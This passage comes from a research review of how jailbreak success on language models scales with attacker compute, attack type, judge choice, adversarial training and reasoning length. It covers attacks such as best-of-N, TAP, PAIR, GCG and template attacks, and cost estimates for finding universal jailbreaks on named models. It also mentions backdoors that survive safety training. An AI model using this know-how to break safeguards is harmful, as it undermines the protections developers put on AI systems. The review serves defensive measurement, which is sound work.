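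One proposed explanation of how added text might have this effect uses a spin glass, a model of disordered magnets. In this toy version of a language model, each request creates a landscape over strings of two-valued tokens, and responses collect in its valleys, some of which count as unsafe. Attack text tilts the landscape toward the unsafe valleys. A slight tilt leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, so the power law still holds. A strong tilt gives every request some chance of an unsafe response, and the exponential factor appears. The mechanism is coherent, but the model generates only binary strings, and the main evidence linking it to real language models is that both produce curves of the same shape.

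Under a pure power law, there is a long tail of requests that only enormous attack budgets can break. With an exponential factor, that tail disappears soon after N passes 1/μ. A defender who has measured only the early part of the curve could therefore overestimate how well the model resists larger budgets.

### A slope that keeps changing

Biroli disputes this explanation, arguing that the power-law part of the curve has no fixed exponent and that the exponential part may come from the list of requests.

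In the proposal, which starts from the physics of glasses, a response has to get over a barrier to pass from refusal to compliance. Each request has its own barrier, and each random alteration of the prompt adds a random height to it. A higher sampling temperature helps the response overcome only the added height. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the request's own barrier, the average and spread of the request's susceptibility to alterations, and the correlation between barrier and susceptibility.

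For ASR@N with one response per altered prompt, only the average p of each request matters. The model implies that ln p is roughly normally distributed across requests, so p is roughly log-normal. Near zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution. The unbroken share therefore falls more and more steeply on a log-log plot. If σ is the standard deviation of ln p, the local exponent (the slope at a given N) eventually grows in proportion to (ln N)/σ². When difficulty varies widely, the exponent changes slowly enough to look constant while N grows by a factor of 10 or even 100.

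Biroli fitted this model to data from five open-weight language models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and tested the extrapolation to 10,000 altered prompts per request on two of them, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct. The table shows the local exponent for the 7-billion-parameter version, with responses graded by the HarmBench judge. The fit used 100 altered prompts per request, so the last three columns are forecasts.

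| Altered prompts per request | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured local exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A constant exponent clearly does not fit here. No single request made up more than half of the unbroken share at any point in this range, so one unusually resistant request cannot explain the drift. Between 100 and 10,000 altered prompts, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by about 7%, while a Beta distribution fitted to the same experiment was off by a factor of about 1.7. With a more lenient judge, the typical errors grew to a factor of 1.2 for the log-normal and 1.9 for the Beta. The log-normal model was also more accurate on requests left out of the fit.

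In this test, each of the 100 altered prompts received 300 responses, so the forecast used 30,000 responses per request to predict the outcome of only 10,000. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that a tester can forecast a large attack from a small one. Feng and colleagues tested that with 100 responses per request.

Biroli's long runs also relied on noise inside the model, which an outsider cannot add. The results of a smaller experiment with misspelled prompts fitted the same family of distributions, but it stopped at 100 altered prompts. Another check used 200 HarmBench requests. Under the stricter ways of grading, 1,950 attempts never succeeded on 86 to 135 of them, and every formula forecast the share of unbroken requests almost equally well. The formulas can be told apart only once an attack has succeeded on most of the requests.

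Other experiments support the mechanism more directly. The barrier model used data at temperature 1 to predict success rates at four other temperatures, with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a version in which temperature affects the whole barrier. Biroli also found a direction inside the 3-billion-parameter model that tracks how much a given alteration adds to the barrier's height. Shifting the noise by one standard deviation to lower that height raised the flagged rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and shifting it the other way cut the rate to 2.2%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. However, these results concern the effect of altering a prompt, and the evidence for the log-normal spread between requests is still only how well it fits the data.

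The same framework helps explain why fresh alterations work better than repetition in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. All M responses to one altered prompt have the same success probability, p. Averaged over alterations, the chance that all M fail is at least as high as with M fresh alterations, whatever the distribution of p. Repetition can still save compute, because a model can process a prompt once and generate several responses to it. If processing the prompt takes as much compute as generating one response, Biroli's fit for the 3-billion-parameter model implies that an attack needs the least compute with about four responses per altered prompt.

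If two models trained to refuse have the same average barrier, the one whose barrier varies more between requests is weaker against short attacks, because some requests are easy, and stronger against very long ones, because others are extremely hard. A developer can't tell how much the barrier varies from a single score at one budget.

### Where the exponential part comes from

Any finite list of breakable requests has a hardest one. Once the attack has broken the others, the curve follows its failure rate on that last request, and the failure rate on a single request always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Biroli argues that this could explain the crossover that Halder and colleagues report.

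The two explanations make different predictions for longer lists of requests. If every possible request has at least probability p₀ of succeeding on each attempt, the exponential part should begin near 1/p₀ attempts, however long the list is. If the exponential part comes from the list itself, it should begin later for longer lists, because their hardest request is usually harder. Biroli drew random subsets of various sizes from 400 requests and found that the exponential part did begin later in larger subsets. This decides between the explanations only for those models and that attack, since the analysis did not include Halder and colleagues' data. An attack that uses optimized text could still have a minimum success probability across all requests, even if one that uses random noise does not.

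Judge errors can create a floor too, since a judge that flags a fixed fraction of harmless responses makes every request look breakable. In Biroli's data, the 3-billion-parameter model's curve turned exponential at around 100 attempts with the lenient judge. The 20 hardest requests determined that part of the curve, and the judge flagged roughly 1.4% of the responses to them. The blind human check included 97 responses to these requests that only the lenient judge had flagged, and just two were harmful. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the curve did not turn exponential within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model predicts the change at about 20,000.

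A crossover in a published curve could reflect a real weakness, a short list or a judge that raises false alarms. To tell which, a tester would need to lengthen the list and have people read the flagged responses to the hardest requests, where false alarms distort the results most.

### One pair of measurements, four forecasts

Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an ASR of 41% at 100 attempts per request and 78% at 10,000. If −log(ASR) keeps following a power law, as in the original formula, breaking 99% of the requests would take about 1 billion attempts per request.

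The theory, however, is about the unbroken share, 1 − ASR. The two quantities agree near 100% but not at the lower of these points, where −ln(0.41) = 0.89 and 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. Fitting a power law to the unbroken share gives

α = ln(0.59/0.22) / ln 100 ≈ 0.2142

N = 10,000 × (0.22/0.01)^(1/0.2142) ≈ 18 billion

This seemingly minor change multiplies the answer by 18. The table also includes two other curves through the same points. One multiplies the power law in the unbroken share by an exponential factor to account for a floor of one in a million, and the other assumes that difficulty is log-normally distributed.

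| Curve | ASR@1,000 | Attempts for 90% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in −log(ASR) | 62.5% | 220,000 | 1 billion |
| Power law in 1 − ASR | 64.0% | 400,000 | 18 billion |
| Power law in 1 − ASR, with floor | 64.0% | 180,000 | 2 million |
| Log-normal difficulty | 60.7% | 100,000 | 12 million |

The measured ASR at 1,000 attempts was 62.7%, closest to the original formula. But the highest and lowest values in that column differ by only 3.3 points, or about five of the 159 requests. The curves give numbers of attempts within a factor of four of each other up to an ASR of 90%, but differ by a factor of about 9,000 at 99%. A floor of one in a million changes the unbroken share at 10,000 attempts by only 1% of its value, too little to detect in the data, but it cuts the attempts needed to reach 99% from 18 billion to 2 million.

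The fitting procedure also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the original formula to the whole Sonnet curve by least squares and got a = 3.436 and b = 0.312, which puts 99% success at roughly 130 million attempts, an eighth of the estimate from the two points. Any of these methods gives a reasonable forecast one power of ten beyond the data, but at four or five powers of ten the forecast depends mostly on the choice of formula.

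### What an exponent describes

The exponent depends partly on the model, but it is not simply a measure of robustness. On the same mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found exponents that rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. Biroli attacked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same amount of noise before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The typical probability of success per attempt fell from about 50% to about 1%, and the standard deviation of ln p grew from 0.3 to 1.8. Training made the model harder to break and also changed the shape of its curve by widening the spread of difficulty.

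But the attack matters just as much. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that ADV-LLM beat random text changes on the first attempt. Random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM had an α of 1.44, probably because its developers had trained it against a close relative of that model. A ranking of attacks or models by their success at one budget can therefore be wrong at another.

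The exponent α depends on the judge, even when the target and the attack stay the same. For attacks using random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.81 with the HarmBench judge and 0.54 with GPT-4.1 mini. Ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share by a factor of 6.5 at the first value and 3.5 at the second.

Finally, the exponent depends on which requests are in the set. If a set mixes two categories that follow power laws with exponents of 0.2 and 0.6, nearly all the requests still unbroken at large N come from the 0.2 category, so the combined curve takes on that category's slope. This happens even if the category is a small part of the set, but at a larger N. An exponent therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, request set, attack and judge. A developer who replaces the judge, or drops a few requests that never seem to break, has to measure the exponent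 again.

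## Comparisons of attacks on a common budget

Best-of-N sampling broke 89% of requests to GPT-4o when Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts per request. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it with only 100 calls to the target model per request, and it broke 54.5%. An attack called TAP broke 85% with the same number of calls.

Comparisons of attacks can be unfair even when they use the same requests and the same judge, because papers usually run each attack with whatever number of attempts its designers chose. A fair comparison has to give every attack the same budget, whether measured in target calls, compute or money.

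These comparisons cover four families of attacks. Random resampling is the method used in best-of-N. Template attacks insert the request into ready-made texts from a short list. In refinement attacks such as PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the request, usually based on the target's responses to earlier versions. Gradient search, of which GCG is the best-known example, uses the target's internal calculations to find small changes to the prompt that make compliance more likely.

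### Equal numbers of target calls

He et al. gave 11 attacks up to 100 target calls per request. They counted every response from the target toward this limit, including refusals and responses during an attack's warm-up. The targets were GPT-4o and four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They used Llama Guard 4, a model that detects harmful content, to judge the responses.

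The ranking of the attacks changed with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. The test had 200 requests, so these gaps were 34 and nine requests. The order also reversed on JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 requests. The table gives the average success rate over all five targets.

| Target calls | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
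|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which combines rewriting by an attacking model with ready-made scenarios, leads at every budget. The order of the other attacks depends on the budget. TAP is ahead of best-of-N up to 10 calls, ties with it at 30 and then falls behind.

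Best-of-N's late lead is less certain than TAP's early one. The targets ran at temperature 0, which tends to hurt best-of-N, so the attack might do better at normal temperatures. But an automatic judge graded the responses, and false positives may have raised best-of-N's score.

Templates did very well on small budgets. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the HarmBench requests with at most eight calls each, while best-of-N reached 81.3% with up to 100. But once all eight templates have failed, the attacker has no more prompts to try. The templates also worked much less well on newer commercial models. In a second experiment, with GPT-4o as the judge, CodeAttack succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests to the two gpt-oss models, but only 33% on GPT-5 and 11% each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

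An attack that makes fewer calls to the target may make more calls to the attacking model. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed only one target call per request, but it made an average of 17 calls to its attacking model first. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and an average of 7 attacker calls. Only three of the refinement attacks reached 90% within 100 target calls. ReNeLLM did so with up to 4 target calls and about 30 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed up to 82 target calls but only about 20 attacker calls. The ReNeLLM figures exclude its calls to a separate filter model, so its full overhead is larger.

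The better attack therefore depends on whether the attacker is more limited in requests or in compute. An attacker who risks losing an account after a few suspicious requests has good reason to do most of the work on a private model, while one with many accounts and little hardware would rather send more requests to the target.

### Equal amounts of compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks on a common scale by counting FLOPs. Their risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken within a given number of steps against the average compute spent per request up to that point. Once a request is broken, no more compute is counted for it. The compute to 50% risk is the average compute per request at which the curve first reaches half of the requests, and it is infinite if the attack never breaks half of them.

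They measured this for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, allowing each attack at most 10 steps. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of FLOPs.

| Parameters | Templates | Refinement (PAIR) | Gradient search (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
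| Increase from smallest to largest | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 20 times |

Most of the twentyfold increase in compute for gradient search comes from running a larger model rather than from greater robustness. Nearly all the compute in a GCG step goes into running the target on candidate prompts, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the number of steps an attacker needs grew far less than twentyfold. With templates and PAIR, part of the compute goes into running a judge and, for PAIR, an attacking model, whose sizes stay the same whatever the target.

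The success rates after 10 steps do not depend on how much compute each step uses. They fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest for gradient search, the most compute-intensive method, but only from 99% to 94% for templates, the least compute-intensive.

Further training did not always make a model more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four versions of Tulu 3, an open model, each from a different stage of training. Template attacks succeeded on every request to the version that had only learned to predict text. The success rate fell to 50% after training on example answers, then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 9 trillion to 52 trillion FLOPs after training on example answers, then fell to 26 trillion by the last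 stage. One explanation in the paper is that rewards for correct answers can weaken a model's habit of refusing. A developer who tests an early version and releases a later one could badly overestimate how hard the released model is to break.

Even training aimed at safety had mixed results. Safety-focused reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B cut PAIR's success from 98% to 75%, hardly affected templates (86% to 83%), and raised the success of gradient search (GCG) from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything a person would write. The protection also varied by subject, with attackers needing about five times as much compute for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests.

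Ten steps is a very small budget for gradient search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that GCG normally runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which is 200 times as many candidates in total as Ehghaghi and colleagues tried. The adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' paper succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defenses, whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defenses would break and assumed an attacker with plenty of compute, so their result doesn't show how much compute is needed to break them.

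A count of FLOPs also leaves out the work of inventing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the compute of every model an attack uses, but notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would still count as zero FLOPs. It argues that such jailbreaks have limited value because developers soon patch them. CodeAttack's poor results on newer models fit that argument, although those models may be more robust for other reasons.

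Gradient search takes so much compute partly because of how researchers run it. They typically optimize a prompt and then generate one response to it at temperature 0. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that one optimization step can take up to 100 times as much compute as sampling one more response of 256 tokens. Stopping optimization earlier and sampling more responses to the resulting prompt reduced total compute by up to a factor of 100 and changed which models looked most robust.

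### A curve with a ceiling

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) measured how attack success grows with compute for gradient search, refinement, sampling and a genetic method, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful prompts. Attacks that rewrote prompts usually achieved more per FLOP than those that relied on optimization. They also made better progress when both kinds of attack started from the same prompt. Attacks succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other kinds of request.

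Wang and colleagues describe the growth with a saturating exponential. In its simplest form, the success S at compute C is

S(C) = S_max·(1 − e^(−C/C₀))

S_max is the curve's ceiling, which can be well below 100%, and C₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Each additional C₀ of compute removes about 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. If the share of unbroken requests instead follows a power law, attack success keeps approaching 100%, though ever more slowly.

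Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests with 100 units of compute and 60% with 200. Both kinds of curve can pass through these points. The saturating exponential in the table has an assumed ceiling of 80%.

| Units of compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating exponential | 40% | 60% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Power law in the unbroken share | 40% | 60% | 73% | 84% | 96% |

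At 400 units, the curves are less than 2 points apart, too close for a test on 100 or 200 requests to separate. At 10,000 units, 20% of the requests remain unbroken on one curve and 4% on the other. Someone extrapolating from a short experiment therefore needs a reason other than the data to expect a ceiling.

Some attacks level off for clear reasons. A template attack run at temperature 0 must stop improving when the templates run out. Success also leveled off when Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent them to Qwen3 8B. It rose quickly at first but reached only 15% after 10 steps. More compute on the small model made the strings work better against that model but not against the larger one.

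Such a ceiling applies to one attack on one target. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepInception, a set of eight templates, leveled off at 56.5% of the HarmBench requests. CodeAttack, also with eight templates, reached 95.5%, and ReNeLLM reached 99%. A tester who used only DeepInception would have been wrong to treat the remaining requests as safe. Its success rate leveled off because it ran out of prompts, and most of those requests were still easy to break with other attacks.

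### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

Dollar prices let researchers compare commercial models whose size and computing costs are secret. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, estimates such prices. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompts that work on at least 75% of the test requests in an area of misuse. The areas were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each.

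The researchers collected 67 building blocks from published and informal sources and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The researchers first tried each candidate on eight requests per area, and ran larger tests only on those that succeeded on at least half. The results below are from July 2026 and include candidates that were universal in at least one area.

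| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Using the rule of three, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak in any one area would cost at least $14,200 for the last two models, if one exists. They found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, so the same lower limit applies to Grok and Gemini in that area.

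The bound applies only to this pool of prompts and this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the target, which they say can be especially effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

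Judge errors matter less here than in best-of-N experiments. In a check of 600 responses against human labels, the automatic judges counted about 2% of failures as successes and missed about 24% of successes. A universal jailbreak has to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests, so a few false positives are unlikely to make a jailbreak look universal. Because the judges missed some successes, the true number of universal jailbreaks was probably higher than the number reported.

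Timm and colleagues also calculated how much an attacker saves by screening candidates. Their simulated attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests. For Grok, this costs $102 to $206 per area, not counting biology, compared with $719 to $954 if every candidate gets the full test. For Gemini, the ranges are $307 to $581 with screening and $1,900 to $6,200 without. Across areas and models, screening reduces the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11.

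### More capable attackers

The success of a refinement attack also depends on the model that does the rewriting. In tests of more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, success followed an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when plotted against the difference in capability between the two models. On such a curve, success is very rare when the attacker is far less capable than its target, rises steeply as the attacker's relative capability increases, and is nearly certain when the attacker is far more capable. Success also correlated with scores on social science questions, which may mean that skill at persuasion matters.

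If this pattern holds, an attacker of fixed ability, including a human expert, will become less effective as target models improve. But each stronger open-weight model gives attackers a better tool against systems already in use.

He and colleagues used small attacking models of about 7 billion parameters, so their results may understate what refinement can do with a stronger model. One refinement attack, AutoDAN, varied widely even between two attacking models of similar size, breaking an average of 27.7% of the HarmBench requests with a Qwen model and 49.0% with a Mistral model. For most of the other attacks, switching models changed the success rate by 5 percentage points or less.

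### What adaptive search saves

One measure of adaptive search's advantage over blind sampling is the factor by which a blind attacker must multiply the budget to get the same result. The table lists the measured factors, along with one for choosing candidates by experience.

| Comparison | Saving | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| TAP instead of best-of-N, five older targets, at about 37% success | about 2 times | target calls |
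| The same, at 60% success | none | target calls |
| TAP instead of best-of-N, three newer commercial models, at about 7% success | roughly 7 times | target calls |
| Screening candidates before a full test | 5 to 11 times | dollars |
| Expert instead of random candidates, Grok 4.5 | 12 times | candidates |
| Expert instead of random candidates, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 times | candidates |

The sevenfold saving in calls comes from a test by He and colleagues on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP broke 7.7% of requests within 3 calls, while best-of-N needed 20 calls to reach 7.0%. These are only 23 and 21 successes out of 300, so the sevenfold figure is uncertain. TAP also averaged about 47 attacker calls per request over the full 20-call test, while best-of-N made none.

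TAP may not have gained this advantage by learning from the target. Its first prompt, written before the target had responded, succeeded on 3.7% of requests, almost as many as best-of-N did in ten calls. Three independent prompts of that quality could succeed on up to 1 − 0.963³ = 10.7% of requests, more than TAP achieved with feedback. Most of the saving could therefore come simply from having a language model rewrite the request.

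PAIR gives better evidence that prompts improve during the search. On the five older targets, its success rate rose from 0.8% after one call to 29.8% after five. Five independent tries at the first attempt's success rate would have reached at most 3.9%, so the later prompts must have been much better than the first. But PAIR started so low that after five calls it was only slightly ahead of best-of-N, and by ten it had fallen behind.

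Better prompts can help an attack more than feedback does. He and colleagues built an attack that ignores the target's earlier responses, and it succeeded on 70% of requests to the three newer models within 20 calls, compared with 35% for TAP. Hughes and colleagues also used no feedback when they got a 28-fold saving by adding many-shot jailbreaking to random changes. The expert in the *AI Security Leaderboard* relied on experience of what usually works and did not tailor the candidates to any one model.

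On Grok and Gemini, expert and random candidates had their highest success rates in largely the same areas, with a correlation of 0.93. Neither the expert nor random search found universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models, expertise made known kinds of weakness much easier to find without revealing new ones.

Feedback also helps an attack little when every failure looks the same. On gpt-oss-120b, TAP broke 22.5% of the HarmBench requests within 100 calls, while best-of-N broke 71.0%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy based on the target's last response, had a success rate of 92.0% on Llama 3.1 8B but 16.0% on gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that a refusal gives the attack little information. An imitator that does honest work on every prompt without its trigger would pose the same difficulty,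 because its ordinary responses would not show a tester which prompts are closer to the trigger.

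## Experiments that vary both attacker and defender compute

In the comparisons above, attackers used increasing amounts of compute against an unchanged target. Developers can also use compute for defense, either by training a model against attacks before release or by letting it reason for longer before each response. The training happens once, while longer reasoning adds compute to every response, including those to the many users who mean no harm. The value of either defense depends on how much it adds to the resources an attacker needs.

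### How adversarial training works

The developer attacks the current model and collects inputs that make it fail. They then train the model on these inputs, paired with the correct answers, along with ordinary examples. The cycle repeats with new attacks on the improved model. Both the search for failures and the training use compute.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran this cycle on two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). They turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. The tasks included recognizing spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the more harmless of two conversations. An attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the experiment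 needed no judge.

The main attack, GCG, optimized ten tokens near the end of the input. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool. They also strengthened the attack over the rounds, from 8 optimization steps to 64.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round took much more.

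### When both sides double their compute

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute GCG needed per input to reach a 2% success rate at different stages of the training. On a log-log plot of this compute against the defender's training compute, the trend line for each model size rose with a slope below 1.

If A is the attacker's compute, D the defender's and s the slope, then

A = k·D^s

Doubling D multiplies A by 2^s, which is less than 2 when s is below 1. If s is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs 41% more compute when the defender doubles its compute, and 10 times as much when the defender uses 100 times as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has more than it needs to keep its success rate at 2%, so the success rate rises.

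This scaling favors the attacker, but the attacker's total compute can still be larger than the defender's. The plot shows attack compute for a single input, whereas the training protects the model on every input and against every attacker.

The appendix of the paper describes how success grows with attack compute κ when the trend is a straight line in the logarithm of the odds:

ASR / (1 − ASR) = c·κ^a

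When success is rare, the ASR grows as a power law. When the ASR is near 100%, the failure rate falls as a power law, much like the unbroken share in best-of-N sampling. If a = 0.5 and an attack starts at a 2% ASR, 100 times as much compute raises the ASR to 17%, and 10,000 times as much raises it to 67%. A model that holds attacks to 2% success at one amount of compute can therefore fail often at a much larger one.

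Howe and colleagues still think that defenders could gain the advantage in the long run, because the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. Suppose that training a small model against attacks takes one unit of compute, and attacking it also takes one unit. Using a second unit to train the same model might raise the compute needed for an attack to 1.4 units, while using both units to train a larger model might raise it to 3. A developer who keeps moving to larger models could then make attack compute grow faster than defense compute, even though the slope of the line for each model size is below 1.

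This depends on the trend continuing and on which compute is counted for the defender. The plot leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model (its initial training on text) and to run it for users. Part of the attacker's extra compute also comes from running a larger model during the search, as in the comparison of model sizes by Ehghaghi and colleagues. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack.

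### Attacks that the training did not cover

The models trained against GCG also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. Robustness carried over less well when the attack string was in a different position. With the string inserted 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. With the string at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues ran this last test with only one random seed because it took much more compute.

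Training against a weak attack gave limited protection from a strong one. Training on random tokens lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

The slopes in the main plot describe a favorable case for the defender, because the attacker uses the method that the model trained against. Howe and colleagues found that the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack was new to the model. An attacker who finds a method that the training didn't cover gets past much of that training without having to match the defender's compute.

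### How defense costs grow with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to study how much adversarial training models of different sizes need. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a method because it gives an attractive result.

The main analysis covered 16 training runs on the spam task, two for each of eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each run, Canale added up the compute spent on search and training until the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next checkpoint. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

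The defense compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defense compute. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N in this family, so defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

This fits the shift that Howe and colleagues expected. A fixed number of GCG steps also takes compute in proportion to N, so the attack in this test used about 340 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the fitted defense compute grew only about 33-fold. But pretraining compute also grew 340-fold. If the developer had to build the larger model just to gain robustness, the defender's total compute would have grown as fast as the attacker's.

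The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests, because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, gave an estimate of 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87. The other tasks gave exponents of 0.35 to 0.49. With training on random tokens, no model ever reached the 10% target against GCG, so there was no exponent to estimate.

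These results concern small classifiers facing one family of attacks, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. A chat assistant has to recognize many kinds of harmful requests and can fail in far more ways than choosing the wrong label. Adversarial training also depends on finding the failures first. In a separate pilot by Canale, a planted backdoor usually survived safety training that did not include its trigger.

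### Measuring what a defense costs the attacker

For chat models, *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attacker averages 10 calls per request against the undefended model and succeeds on half the requests, which comes to 20 calls per success. If a defense raises the average to 30 calls and cuts the success rate to 10%, a success takes an average of 300 calls, and the ratio is 15.

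The compute figures from Ehghaghi and colleagues allow a similar comparison for safety-focused reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B. With this training, the compute needed to break half of the requests rose by a factor of 1.4 for PAIR and 1.2 for templates. For GCG, it fell to 189 trillion FLOPs, whereas without the training GCG did not break half of the requests within its ten-step limit. One defense can therefore have a ratio above 1 for some attacks and below 1 for another.

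These ratios leave out the defender's compute, which a developer also needs to know to compare defenses. A defense that raises the compute needed for an attack by 40% may be worthwhile if it adds 1% to training compute, but is much less attractive if it doubles the compute needed for every response.

### Longer reasoning as a defense

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini worked on a problem. They did not train the models against the attacks they tested.

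Many of the tests used arithmetic or harder mathematics problems. The attacker controlled the text of a marked passage in the prompt, which the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker won if the model answered 42, added one to the correct answer, or multiplied it by seven. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior, and its budget was the length of the passage. Another used a language model to revise the passage after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

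A larger attack budget raised the success rate, but at any fixed length of the example-filled passage, success tended toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. With enough reasoning, the success rate fell to zero in most settings tested.

There were several exceptions:

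- **Harmful requests.** The revising attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed the obvious bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies, since answering the revised question may have been allowed.
- **Attacks on the model's internals.** Optimizing the numerical vectors that represent the input remained quite effective when the attacker could change enough of them, although longer reasoning still helped.
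- **Shortened reasoning.** Some prompts induced the model to think less, which made it more vulnerable. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.
- **Very little reasoning.** In some tests, a small increase in reasoning at first helped the attacker, probably because the model had previously been unable to follow the attacker's pattern.

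The first exception matters most for jailbreaks. More reasoning did increase robustness to a fixed list of 35 known jailbreak techniques, but the experiment gives little evidence that reasoning stops an attacker who keeps rewriting a request.

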